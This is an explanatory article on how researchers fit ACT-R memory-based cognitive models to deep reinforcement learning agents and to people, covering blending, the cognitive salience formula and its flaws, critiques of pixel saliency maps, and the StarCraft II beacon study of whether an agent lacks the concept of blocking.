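# Using cognitive models of human decision-making to explain deep reinforcement learning agents

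## What does it mean to model a person and a deep reinforcement learning agent in the same terms?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns what to do by trying actions and receiving rewards. A deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) agent uses a neural network to learn. Such agents have learned to play Atari games, chess, Go and StarCraft II and to control robots, in several cases better than skilled people. Training produces a large set of numerical weights that determine what the agent does in every situation, but nobody can read the reason for an action from these weights.

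Psychologists have a similar difficulty with people, and one of their tools is the cognitive model, a program or set of equations that describes how a mind turns information into choices. Experimenters can check the model's predictions against the choices people make. In 2018, a group at Carnegie Mellon University and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point began to build cognitive models of deep RL agents. By 2020, they had fitted one model to an agent's play and another of the same kind to a person's play of the same game, so that they could compare the two models instead of a brain and a network.

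### How a deep RL agent learns

An agent acts in an environment one step at a time. The state is the situation it faces, for instance the position of everything on a game board. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, where a trainer supplies the correct answer to every example. A reinforcement learner is never shown the correct answer, so it has to try different actions to find out which ones lead to reward.

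Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, and the sum of all these discounted rewards is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an example from Murphy's (2024) *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 has a return of 0.86 if it reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17 steps, so the shorter route is slightly better. The value of a state, V(s), is the agent's average return when it starts there and follows its policy.

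The agents in the Carnegie Mellon studies learned by a method called advantage actor-critic, or A2C. The actor is the policy and the critic is a running estimate of V, and the method trains both at once. Suppose the agent goes from state s to state s′ and collects reward r. The critic's estimates show whether the step turned out better or worse than expected:

advantage = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

For example, an agent might be learning to reach a goal at the right-hand end of a corridor, where only the goal gives a reward. Partway through training, the critic's estimates are 0.50 for the agent's present square, 0.70 for the square to the right and 0.30 for the square to the left. If the agent steps right, the advantage is 0 + 0.99 × 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.193. Because this is positive, the update makes "right" a little more probable on that square. It also raises the critic's estimate for the square from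 0.50 towards 0.693. A step to the left would have an advantage of −0.203 and would make "left" less probable. After many thousands of such updates, the agent heads for the goal.

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method as A3C, in which many copies of the agent play at once and each updates the shared network as soon as it finishes a stretch of play. In A2C, as OpenAI explained when it released its code, the program waits until every copy has finished a segment of, say, 20 steps and then makes one update from the average. In practice, the advantage therefore draws on several steps of reward. Mnih and colleagues also added a term that rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, which discourages the agent from settling too early on a poor habit. The actor and critic share most of a single network, which outputs a probability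 for each action and one number for the value of the state. These outputs show an observer what the trained agent is likely to do and how much future reward it predicts, but not the reasons for either.

Some of this vocabulary already applies to both people and agents. *Reinforcement Learning* (Collins, 2024), an encyclopedia entry for cognitive scientists, defines the process for an agent "biological or artificial". Neuroscientists know the one-step advantage above as reward prediction error, the leading account of what dopamine neurons signal. But this common ground is limited. As Botvinick and colleagues point out, "reinforcement learning" names a problem that many different architectures and algorithms can solve. A person and an agent may both learn from reward and still decide in quite different ways, so comparing how they decide requires a theory of decision-making.

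### What goes into a cognitive model

A simple cognitive model of a person choosing repeatedly between two slot machines has an estimate of what each machine pays, a learning rate that sets how far each new result moves the estimate, and a rule that turns the two estimates into a probability of choosing each machine. To fit the model, the modeller searches for the learning rate that best predicts the choices the person made. The fitted rate then describes the person, and a high rate means they react strongly to the latest result.

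A modeller who builds each model from scratch can always add a mechanism to make it fit the data. A cognitive architecture removes much of this freedom. It uses the same mechanisms of memory, attention and pattern matching for all tasks, and the modeller supplies only the knowledge each task requires. The Carnegie Mellon group used ACT-R, a general computational theory of human cognition that the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed over several decades.

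*Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture* (Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2018) outlines ACT-R, which has separate modules for separate kinds of information. The two that matter most here are declarative memory and the production system. Declarative memory holds what a person can attend to and usually put into words. It stores this knowledge as chunks, which are small records with named slots. A chunk for one moment of a game might hold the distance to the goal, the direction of an opponent and the move the player made. The production system holds skills as if-then rules. If the current situation matches a rule's condition, the rule may fire and change something. If several rules match, ACT-R fires the one with the highest utility.

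ACT-R reproduces the limits on human performance through the way its memory works. Each chunk has an activation, a number that rises with how recently and how often the chunk has come up. Links to the current focus of attention raise the activation, and any mismatch with the retrieval request lowers it. ACT-R then adds random noise and normally returns the most active chunk. So an ACT-R model forgets, confuses similar cases and sometimes recalls the wrong one, much as people do.

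Somers and colleagues count these limits as an advantage for explanation. A deep RL agent can respond to any number of features at once, and an explanation that listed them all would leave the observer to work out which ones mattered, which the explanation was supposed to do. A model under human constraints ought to yield an account short enough for a person to use. ACT-R also works at two levels. Its chunks and rules are symbols that a person can read, and beneath them are continuous quantities, such as activation, that connect more easily to a neural network.

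A study may use only part of ACT-R. *Cognitive Architectures for Introspecting Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues, 2020) uses only its declarative memory, without production rules, vision or motor control. The model is instance-based: it decides by recalling similar past situations and what the player did in them. The paper calls it "very simplistic" because it mimics past behaviour without accounting for the consequences. Since such a model draws on only part of ACT-R's theory of memory, rather than its whole theory of the mind, the case for expecting human-sized explanations from it is correspondingly weaker.

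### Three ways to compare a person with an agent

The oldest way to compare a person and an agent is by score. Mnih and colleagues reported their results on 57 Atari games as human-normalised scores, where random play is 0% and a human tester's score is 100%. After four days of training, their agent with a recurrent memory had a mean of 623.0% and a median of 112.6%. The version without that memory had a lower mean, 496.8%, and a slightly higher median, 116.6%. On the median game, both agents did a little better than the tester, and a minority of games with extremely high normalised scores raised the means. Such scores are useful for ranking algorithms, but they don't distinguish an agent that plays as the tester did from one that collects points in a quite different way.

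Another option is to give the person and the agent the same controlled test. Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Psychlab*. A rich game requires several abilities at once and permits several strategies, so success in it does not show which abilities a person or an agent has. For 150 years, psychologists have addressed this problem with laboratory experiments that isolate one ability at a time. Leibo's group at DeepMind built a laboratory for such experiments inside a 3D game world. The agent stands before a simulated computer monitor and answers by looking at one of the items on it, while a human participant steers the same gaze with a mouse. The group supplied eight classical tasks, including visual search, tracking several moving objects, and judging which way a cloud of dots is drifting.

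They then examined the eyesight of UNREAL, one of the strongest deep RL agents of the time. In the acuity test, the observer reports where the gap lies in a C-shaped ring. The test gets harder when the observer succeeds and easier when it fails, to find the smallest ring the observer can manage. UNREAL had poorer acuity than a person who saw the screen at the same resolution. It also learned faster about large objects than about small ones. These results led the researchers to make a change that game scores would not have suggested. They gave the agent a simple version of the fovea, the sharp centre of human vision, and its performance rose both in Psychlab and in a laser tag game that they had not designed for the purpose.

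However, a person and an agent can take the same test under different conditions. An experimenter can explain a task to a person in a sentence, whereas UNREAL had to learn it from rewards over a long training, as laboratory monkeys do. Leibo and colleagues warn that such training may involve slow, habit-like learning that a person in a one-hour session never undergoes. They compare reaction times only qualitatively. The human data in their vision study came from one expert observer, who also co-wrote the paper.

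Later work has used larger samples. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) compares 13 people with 10 trained agents that judged noisy motion and answered by moving a simulated arm. The agents traded speed against accuracy and sometimes changed their minds midway, and the critic's estimate at the moment of response closely tracked people's ratings of their own confidence. Agents without recurrent memory and agents trained without noise could also complete the task, but they did not reliably show these human-like patterns. *NiceWebRL* (2025) presents a Python library for putting people into reinforcement learning environments, which researchers can use for such comparisons. In one case study, people and a deep RL model learned in the same gridworld and in a two-dimensional Minecraft-like game, and both tended to reuse a path they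 knew when a better one existed.

A shared test can show whether two players behave alike, but it leaves researchers to judge why. To investigate the reason, they can use the third kind of comparison and fit the same kind of model to both players. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) makes all three comparisons on one task, although it studies language models, which are not deep RL agents of the A2C sort. In this task, the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws repeatedly from four decks of cards and has to discover that two of them pay better in the long run. All the language models scored higher than the human participants. Both groups came to favour the two good decks, but people divided their choices about evenly between those two and the language models did not. The study then fitted both groups with the prospect valence learning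 model, which turns each win or loss into a subjective value and updates an expectation for the deck. The language models had higher learning rates, more sensitivity to the size of outcomes, and a stronger tendency to pick the best-looking deck every time.

Unlike the other two results, the finding that the language models revise their expectations faster and choose less randomly is a hypothesis about how they reach their higher scores. It implies predictions for other tasks, but it also depends on the cognitive model. If the prospect valence equations describe people well and language models badly, the gap in learning rates may reflect the bad fit rather than a real difference in learning.

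Memory-based models of a person and an agent can differ in more than their parameters. They may contain different memories, because the two players did different things in the same situation. A feature such as the distance to an opponent may also influence one model's prediction more than the other's. The Carnegie Mellon group measures this influence as cognitive salience, which is how much the prediction would change if the feature changed slightly.

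### The proposal of 2021

In *Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture*, a journal article that draws together the group's work, Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues (2021) argue that cognitive models can be common ground between human users and deep RL algorithms. They make three claims for the approach and illustrate it with StarCraft II and a gridworld, a game on a small board of squares.

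They claim that casting both the person and the agent as cognitive models provides common mechanisms for comparing their decision-making. In one sense this is true by construction, because the modellers build the same mechanisms into both models. In the 2020 gridworld study, the researchers recorded a person and an A2C agent as each tried to get past a predator, described every move in the same human-readable terms, and loaded the two records into two copies of one memory model. This procedure does not test whether the person and the network themselves share any mechanism.

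The most important claim is that using the same terms lets researchers identify differences between the human model and the agent model. Those differences reflect differences between the players only if each model matches its own player closely enough. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer can vary from one task to the next. In the gridworld, the two models differed slightly in where each player preferred to stand when luring the predator away.

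Finally, they claim to explain the agent's behaviour in terms a human can understand. In *Cognitive-Level Salience for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2019) had already identified the main obstacle, which is that deep RL agents train largely without human supervision, so there is little reason to expect them to form abstractions like ours. Somers and colleagues therefore describe the task in features a person can understand rather than in pixels. This makes the explanation readable, but if the agent relies on something the modeller left out of those features, the explanation cannot include it.

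Somers and colleagues wrote in 2018 that an agent needs explaining when its knowledge does not match the observer's. The agent may have found an optimal but unusual solution, or it may have missed a solution that an expert knows. The task may also have too many features and actions for even an expert to judge efficiently why the agent acted as it did. For the unusual solution and the overly complex task, they want the system to pick out the features the agent responds to. For the missed solution, they want it to find a concept that the expert has and the agent lacks. Their 2018 experiment addressed only the missed solution, using a StarCraft II agent that never learned to walk around an obstacle. The drone simulator they added in 2019 comes closer to the problem of complexity, because the aircraft can combine five directions with three changes of altitude at every step.

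Mitsopoulos and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the comparison might also show when an explanation is due. A system with models of both the user and the agent could predict what each would do next. When the two predictions differ, the user is about to be surprised, and the system could offer its explanation before the user asks.

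## How does a memory-based model predict a decision and show what influenced it?

To detect when a person and an agent are likely to act differently, a system must first predict what each will do. The Carnegie Mellon group's memory-based models predict a player's decision by averaging what the player did in similar past situations. The group derives the cognitive salience of each feature from the exact formula for this average.

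### From a record of play to a prediction

The modeller first chooses a feature vocabulary, the set of human-named features and actions that will describe the task. For the gridworld, Mitsopoulos and colleagues chose the angle and distance to the goal, the angle and distance to the predator, and the distance to each of the four walls. The player could move in four directions or wait. A program records the features and the chosen action at every step of play. Each step becomes one instance, an ACT-R chunk with a slot for every feature and every action. The slot for the chosen action holds a 1, and the other action slots hold 0.

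In a new situation, the model compares the current features with those of every instance in memory and gives each instance i a match score:

M_i = A_i + Σ_k MP · Sim(f_k, v_ik)

Here f_k is the current value of feature k, and v_ik is its value in the stored instance. Sim measures how similar the two values are. By ACT-R's convention, it is 0 when they are identical and negative when they differ. The mismatch penalty, MP, sets how much each difference counts, and the sum runs over all the features.

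A_i is the instance's activation before the model considers how well it matches: random noise plus a base level for recency and frequency. Carnegie Mellon University's *PyACTUp version 2.2.4*, the manual for a Python library of ACT-R's memory equations, defines the base level as

B_i = ln(Σ_j t_ij^(−d))

where t_ij is the time since the instance came up for the j-th time and d is the rate of decay, 0.5 by default. An instance that came up once, four time steps ago, has a base level of ln(4^(−0.5)) = −0.69. If it also came up one step ago, the base level is ln(0.5 + 1) = 0.41, so the model is more likely to recall it.

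A softmax function turns the match scores into recall probabilities:

P_i = e^(M_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(M_j/τ)

The probabilities add up to 1. The temperature, τ, sets how strongly the model favours the best match. When τ is close to 0, nearly all the probability goes to the instance with the highest score, and when τ is very large, all instances have about the same chance.

In the last step, called blending, the model averages the stored decisions:

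V = Σ_i P_i · d_i

To predict whether the player will wait, the model takes d_i from the "wait" slot, which is 1 if the player waited in instance i and 0 otherwise. V is then the sum of the recall probabilities of the instances in which the player waited, and the model uses it as the probability that the player will wait now. The model repeats this calculation for each action and predicts the action with the highest V.

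For example, suppose the memory holds two instances, each with one feature, the distance to the predator on a scale from 0 to 1. The player waited when the distance was 0.2 and moved when it was 0.6. The distance is now 0.3. Suppose also that both instances have the same activation, so A_i makes no difference, that Sim is the negative of the squared difference in distance, and that MP/τ is 10.

| | Instance 1: waited at 0.2 | Instance 2: moved at 0.6 |
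|---|---|---|
| Similarity to 0.3 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Similarity × 10 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Exponential of that | 0.905 | 0.407 |
| Recall probability P_i | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Stored decision d_i for "wait" | 1 | 0 |

The predicted chance of waiting is 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 0 = 0.69.

Averaging works here because each action has its own slot. In the drone simulator, Somers and colleagues instead numbered the 15 possible movements and blended the numbers. In one situation, the blend came to 6.8, which they rounded to movement 7, forward and to the left, along a clear path through the trees. But if half the recall probability belonged to movement 3 and half to movement 11, the blend would also be 7, even if the drone had never made that movement.

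The models of deep RL agents also leave out part of ACT-R's theory of memory. Cranford, Somers and colleagues explain in *Cognitive Salience of Features in Cyber-attacker Decision Making* that the group's earlier work on agents did not use recency and frequency, because there is no reason to expect a trained agent's memory to decay. Without these, the model is close to an ordinary statistical method. In *Cognitively-plausible reinforcement learning in epidemiological agent-based simulations*, Mitsopoulos, Baker and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of memory to simulate people deciding whether to wear masks, also setting the base level and the noise to zero. They describe the model as a linear smoother, which estimates an unknown value by averaging known values from similar cases.

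### Imitating a player and learning from outcomes

The idea of deciding from stored instances comes from a theory of human learning. In *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making*, Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere (2003) proposed that people get better at a changing task by accumulating instances, each containing a situation, an action and the action's utility (how good its outcome was). In their theory, people recognise a new situation by its similarity to past ones and refine these instances as they receive feedback.

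*SpeedyIBL* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2021) sets out this theory as an algorithm. For each available action, the model blends the outcomes that action had in similar situations, then takes the action with the highest blended outcome. It stores the result as a new instance. If the reward arrives only at the end of a series of actions, the model updates the outcomes of the earlier ones.

A memory-based model plays the task itself, so researchers can compare its choices with people's on every trial. Cranford and colleagues describe a test in a computer game where the player chooses which of six computers to attack, then sees a message about whether a defender is watching. Warnings that a defender is watching are sometimes bluffs. A rational attacker would withdraw at every warning and attack on about 33% of trials, but people attacked on about 80%. The instance-based model also attacked far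 more often than a rational attacker would. Its average attack rate correlated with people's across trials (0.73), and its separate runs varied about as much as individual people did.

The models of deep RL agents keep the matching and blending, but they store no outcomes and average the player's actions instead. Suppose that in the example above, the player was caught after waiting at 0.2 and escaped after moving at 0.6. The imitating model would still predict waiting with a probability of 0.69, because the player waited when the predator was near. A model that learned from outcomes would move, because moving had the better result.

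Leaving out the outcomes makes sense when the purpose is to reproduce an agent's behaviour, including its mistakes, but it also limits what the model can explain. An imitating model may show that a player tends to wait when the predator is near, but not that the player waits to lure the predator away from the goal, because the model's memory doesn't record what waiting achieves.

### Deriving cognitive salience

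The salience of a feature is the slope of the prediction V as that feature changes and all the others stay the same. The stored decisions d_i are fixed, so V can change only through the recall probabilities:

dV/df_k = Σ_i d_i · dP_i/df_k

When feature k changes, the match score of instance i changes at the rate MP · Sim′_i, where Sim′_i is the slope of Sim(f_k, v_ik) with respect to f_k. Since the recall probabilities must add up to 1, an instance becomes more likely only if its score rises faster than the average:

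dP_i/df_k = (MP/τ) · P_i · (Sim′_i − Σ_j P_j · Sim′_j)

The sum over j is the average slope across all instances, weighted by recall probability. Substituting this into the previous equation gives the salience:

dV/df_k = (MP/τ) · Σ_i P_i · d_i · (Sim′_i − Σ_j P_j · Sim′_j)

In the two-memory example, the slope of the similarity is −2 × (0.3 − 0.2) = −0.2 for the instance at 0.2 and −2 × (0.3 − 0.6) = 0.6 for the instance at 0.6. Their weighted average is 0.69 × (−0.2) + 0.31 × 0.6 = 0.048. Only the first instance has a 1 in its "wait" slot, so the salience of distance for waiting is

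10 × 0.69 × 1 × (−0.2 − 0.048) = −1.71

The minus sign means that waiting becomes less likely as the predator gets further away. Increasing the distance from 0.30 to 0.31 lowers the predicted chance of waiting from 0.690 to 0.673, which confirms the size of the salience. The salience of distance for moving is +1.71, because the chances of waiting and moving must add up to 1. Cranford and colleagues rank features by the magnitude of their salience, ignoring the sign.

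If we add a second feature, the distance to the goal, with a value of 0.5 in both instances, its similarity has the same slope for both, whatever its present value. Each slope therefore equals the average, so every bracket in the formula is zero, and so is the salience. The model cannot use this feature to choose between its memories. But the player may still pay close attention to the goal, and the salience may be zero only because the record contains no other distance from it.

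A feature can also have low salience even when it affects the prediction. The table below shows the same two instances with either the present distance or the ratio MP/τ changed.

| Distance to predator | MP/τ | Predicted chance of waiting | Salience of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.69 | −1.71 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.50 | −2.00 |
| 0.0 | 10 | 0.96 | −0.30 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.55 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | 100 | over 0.99 | −0.03 |

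In every row, the two memories differ only in distance. The salience of distance peaks when the model's prediction favours neither action, at 0.4, and is much smaller when the predator is so close that the model predicts the player will almost certainly wait. A small salience may therefore mean that a feature hardly matters, or that it already determines the decision so strongly that a slight change would not reverse it.

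The last two rows show that the salience also depends on the modeller's settings. A ratio of 2.5 is realistic, since Thomson, Cranford and colleagues used a mismatch penalty of 2.5 and a temperature of 1 in *A Novel Approach to Intrusion Detection Using a Cognitively-Inspired Algorithm*. The similarity function matters too. If similarity falls linearly with the difference between two values, instead of with its square, and the predator is at 0.1, both instances match less well at the same rate as the predator comes closer, so the salience of distance is exactly zero.

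The method's central equation has been published in two forms. The 2019 paper that introduced cognitive salience omits the stored decision d_i from the formula. Without d_i, the result is always zero, because deviations from a weighted average cancel when they carry the same weights. In the example, 0.69 × (−0.248) + 0.31 × 0.552 = 0. Cranford and colleagues and the PyACTUp manual include d_i, but Thomson and colleagues omitted it again in 2024. The omission is probably an error in the write-up, not the software, because the 2019 paper reports nonzero saliences.

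### A package loader with known faults

Somers and colleagues (2019) tested the method on a problem where they knew the right answer. They simulated a faulty machine that loads a drone with supplies for a lost hiker, who may need any combination of food, water, first aid and a radio. Whatever the hiker needs, the machine always loads food and a radio and never loads water. It loads first aid correctly. The researchers generated one instance for each of the 16 possible combinations of needs, then asked the model about a hiker who needs food and first aid but not water or a radio. An operator who did not know about the faults would have only the predictions and saliences to work from.

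| Package | Predicted loading | Influence of the hiker's needs |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Water | 0 | exactly 0 |
| First aid | 0.68 | near 0 for the other three needs, but not for first aid |
| Radio | 1 | about 10⁻⁸ |

The water result is the best argument for the method. The hiker did not need water and the model predicted that the machine would load none, so the operator would see nothing wrong. But the salience of every need, including water, was zero. The machine had made the right choice for a reason unrelated to the hiker, and it would also load no water for a hiker who urgently needed it.

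An operator needs the prediction as well as the salience, because salience alone cannot distinguish a machine that always loads a package from one that never does. The needs have essentially no influence on the loading of either food or water, and only the predictions of 1 and 0 show which package is always loaded and which never is. A machine that loaded food at random half of the time could also produce saliences near zero, but with a prediction near 0.5.

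The tiny difference between the results for food and water suggests that the 2019 software did multiply by the missing d_i, the stored decision. For water, every stored decision is 0, so every term in the full formula is exactly 0. For food, every stored decision is 1, so the terms should cancel, but rounding can easily leave a remainder of about 10⁻⁸. Without d_i, the program would have produced the same near-zero result for all four packages, and first aid would not have stood out.

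The write-up has other inconsistencies. The text describes the radio as not needed, but the results table lists it as requested. The paper also describes the stored values as successes and failures, and counts loading an unneeded package as a failure. But if the memory had held successes, the values for food would have followed the hiker's need for food, and that need's salience would not have been close to zero. The reported numbers make sense if the memory instead held what the machine loaded.

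Blending lowered the prediction for first aid to 0.68. The correct prediction was 1, because the machine loads first aid exactly when the hiker needs it, but the model gave 32% of its recall probability to instances in which the hiker did not need it. More weight on mismatches would have brought the prediction closer to 1.

A need is also either present or absent, so a slight change in it has no practical meaning. For a yes-or-no feature like this, the operator can switch the value from "no" to "yes" and see what the model predicts. If the operator did this for water, the prediction would stay at 0, which would reveal the fault.

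PyACTUp, a newer software package, divides each salience by the overall size of all the saliences for that decision, so every reported value lies between −1 and 1. This makes features easier to compare within a decision but removes the absolute size of their saliences. The four saliences of about 10⁻⁸ for food would become ordinary-looking numbers, and an operator could mistake rounding error for real influence.

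### Pixel saliency maps and their counterfactual tests

Cognitive salience adapts an older technique, the pixel saliency map, which is an image that highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. Some methods calculate how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. Others blur a patch of the screen or paint over an object, then measure the difference in the output. Somers and colleagues wanted to replace these maps because people often find them hard to interpret, and highlighted pixels do not give a reason for a decision.

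Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had used saliency maps to explain deep RL agents in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. Of 90 papers, 11 drew conclusions from a map, making 46 separate claims. All 46 assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright areas, and 40 also proposed what the agent had learned. Only three came with additional experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as a claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

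Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, using A2C agents trained on two Atari games. They ran the games in Toybox, a version of Atari whose internal state researchers can edit. This let them move an object within the game, rather than blur its image, and check whether the saliency map changed as the explanation implied.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. The tunnel is bright on the saliency map, but Atrey and colleagues found that its brightness depended heavily on its location, not simply on its presence. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. The original map seems to confirm a popular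 belief that agents learn to aim at tunnels, but if they did, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is.

The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The score display was often as salient as the player's own character, so the agent might have been using the score to keep track of its route. The researchers either froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it at intervals with random numbers. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier. But the saliency of the score hardly changed, so the map did not show how the score affected the agent. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

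Atrey and colleagues also found no consistent relationship over 1,000 frames between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, although people watching the game thought enemies became more salient as they approached. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.063 to 0.039. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for confirming them.

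### Does the criticism reach cognitive salience?

Cognitive salience avoids some of these problems. It applies to named features, so nobody has to guess whether a bright patch stands for "tunnel", "ball" or something that only the network distinguishes. The claim that the predator's distance has a salience of −1.71 for waiting is also precise enough to be shown false. And because the number follows directly from the imitating model's equations, it certainly describes that model.

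It is much less certain that cognitive salience describes the agent, and it is weaker than a pixel map in this respect. Researchers make a pixel map by changing the agent's input and observing what the agent's network does, whereas they calculate cognitive salience by changing the input to the imitating model. Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitively-Inspired Salience Computation for Intelligent Agents*, count it as a benefit that the method does not depend on how an agent works inside. But the salience therefore reflects patterns in the agent's recorded behaviour, and a feature can be part of such a pattern without affecting the agent.

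A small change to the two-memory example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent responds only to the predator, but its distance to one of the walls was also 0.2 when it waited and 0.6 when it moved, and is also 0.3 now. The model predicts waiting with a probability of 0.83. It gives both features a salience of −1.12 because their values are identical. The wall therefore appears to matter as much as the predator, although it has no influence on the agent.

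The package-loader test could not reveal this problem because its memory contained every combination of needs exactly once, so the needs were uncorrelated. If every hiker who needed first aid had also needed water, the model would have divided the influence between the two needs. An agent's record is rarely as balanced as the test's memory, because the agent chooses where to go, and a good agent keeps returning to the same few kinds of situation.

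Changing one feature at a time can also produce a situation that the game does not allow. In the gridworld, a player who moves away from the left wall also moves towards the right wall. The model has a separate slot for each distance, and the salience formula varies one while holding the other fixed. The resulting slope is correct for the model but does not correspond to any move in the game.

There is also a risk of fitting an explanation to salience values after seeing them. In one drone example, Somers and colleagues calculated the salience of five vertical strips of the terrain ahead. The strips with trees at the drone's altitude were highly salient, but the only safe strip was not. The researchers had not expected this, and suggested afterwards that the drone avoids danger rather than seeking safety. This may be true, but it resembles the explanations in Atrey and colleagues' survey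 that researchers thought of only after seeing the map.

Evidence from outside the model can help show which features people use. In runs of the hacking game where the instance-based model attacked almost every time, the defender's warning had low salience when it appeared. In a separate experiment, people who attacked that often tended to report ignoring the warning, and a model without the warning as a feature predicted their choices better than one with it. These findings are consistent, but Cranford and colleagues still call for experiments designed specifically to check which features people use.

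Such experiments are easier with an agent than with a person. An agent's network gives a probability for every action, and a researcher can place the agent in any situation the game allows, as often as necessary. To test the salience of −1.71, the researcher would move the predator from 0.30 to 0.31, keep everything else as similar as possible, and see whether the agent's own probability of waiting falls by about 0.017. In a game on a grid, the smallest move is a whole square, so the researcher would compare the agent's response with the model's full prediction for the new position instead of relying on the slope. The 2019 and 2020 papers on cognitive salience report no such test on their agents.

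## Can a cognitive model show that an agent lacks a human concept?

A cognitive model built only from recorded behaviour can give weight to features that the agent's network does not use. In their first study, in 2018, Somers and colleagues instead matched an ACT-R model to the activity of 256 units inside a StarCraft II agent's network. They concluded from the model's mistakes that the agent had no concept of one object blocking the way to another.

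### The beacon game

*StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) introduced software for training agents to play the video game of that name, along with seven small practice games. In the simplest, the player earns a point each time a soldier reaches a beacon, and can do well just by clicking on the beacon. An agent with the network design that Somers and colleagues later adopted averaged 26 points, the same as a human game tester.

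Somers and colleagues made a version with two kinds of beacon, orange for a high reward and green for a low one. When the soldier reaches either, the beacons disappear and a new random arrangement appears, with a green beacon, an orange one, or both. If both appear, the green beacon may be on the straight line between the soldier and the orange one (a blocking scene) or off it (a non-blocking scene).

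The researchers trained an A2C agent until its score levelled off. It always clicked on the most valuable beacon available. The soldier walks straight to wherever the player clicks, so in blocking scenes it ran into the green beacon and collected the low reward. An expert would first click on a spot to one side, but the agent never learned to do this.

### Matching an expert's categories to 256 units

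The agent's network has a layer of 256 units near its end, whose activity at any moment is a vector of 256 numbers. The network uses this vector to calculate which type of action to take, such as a click, and the critic's estimate of future reward.

Somers and colleagues traced the agent through 50 two-minute games and stored examples as ACT-R chunks. Each chunk recorded whether a green beacon was present, whether an orange one was present, whether green was blocking orange, the vector, and the expert's choice of action rather than the agent's. The possible actions were "select-green", "select-orange" and, in blocking scenes, "select-around". The researchers kept up to ten chunks for each kind of scene, choosing ones whose vectors were far apart.

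In a new scene, the model compared the agent's current vector with those in memory by Euclidean (straight-line) distance in 256 dimensions. It recalled the chunk with the nearest vector and predicted the action stored there. It did not use the descriptions of the scenes, and it did not use blending because the actions were categories.

The model then stored a new chunk with the current scene's vector and true description, along with the action it had just recalled. For example, if the vector in a blocking scene was closest to one from a non-blocking scene, the model recalled "select-orange" and created the category Blocking/Select-Orange, which the expert had not supplied. Somers and colleagues call this adaptation, but the model never stored the agent's actual click, so its wrong predictions were not corrected.

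### Confusion in both directions

The researchers ran the model 100 times, with 10 episodes of about 25 scenes in each run. Of the roughly 25,000 predictions, 70.09% matched what the agent did. The table shows how often the model predicted each action.

| Scene | Select-green | Select-orange | Select-around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green only | 99.95% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Orange only | 3.63% | 88.39% | 7.98% |
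| Both, non-blocking | 0.18% | 49.04% | 50.80% |
| Both, blocking | 0.17% | 36.04% | 63.88% |

The agent chose orange whenever it was available, so the model was right in 49.04% of non-blocking scenes and 36.04% of blocking scenes. The paper's text gives 89.39% for orange only, but its table gives 88.39%, which must be correct because the three predictions add up to 100% only with that figure.

Somers and colleagues considered two explanations for the agent's behaviour. It might not know how to go around the green beacon, or it might lack the concept of blocking and so fail to distinguish the two kinds of scene. They favoured the second explanation because the model confused the scenes in both directions. They had predicted that the model would create Blocking/Select-Orange, but it also created Non-Blocking/Select-Around, about 10 times per run.

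This two-way confusion is better evidence than the low accuracy in blocking scenes, which proves little by itself. If the layer clearly distinguished blocking scenes, the model would have recalled "select-around" in nearly all of them and "select-orange" in nearly all the others, even if the agent could not act on the distinction. A layer that represented blocking perfectly would therefore have given an accuracy of 0% in blocking scenes and 100% in the others.

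The researchers suggest using entropy, a measure of how widely predictions are spread, to detect when a human concept does not fit an agent. Calculated from the percentages in the table, entropy is about 0.96 bits in blocking scenes and 1.02 bits in non-blocking scenes, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. It is below 0.01 bits with green only, but 0.62 bits with orange only, where there is nothing to go around. High entropy can therefore come from a poor match as well as from a missing concept.

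The results also give some evidence that the confusion was not complete. The model recalled "select-around" in 63.88% of blocking scenes and 50.80% of non-blocking ones, and these rates would have been equal if the vectors carried no information about blocking. Used as a detector of blocking, the model was right about 56.5% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of scene, compared with 50% for guessing. The layer may have encoded blocking weakly, or it may have encoded something that tends to accompany blocking, such as a greater distance to the orange beacon.

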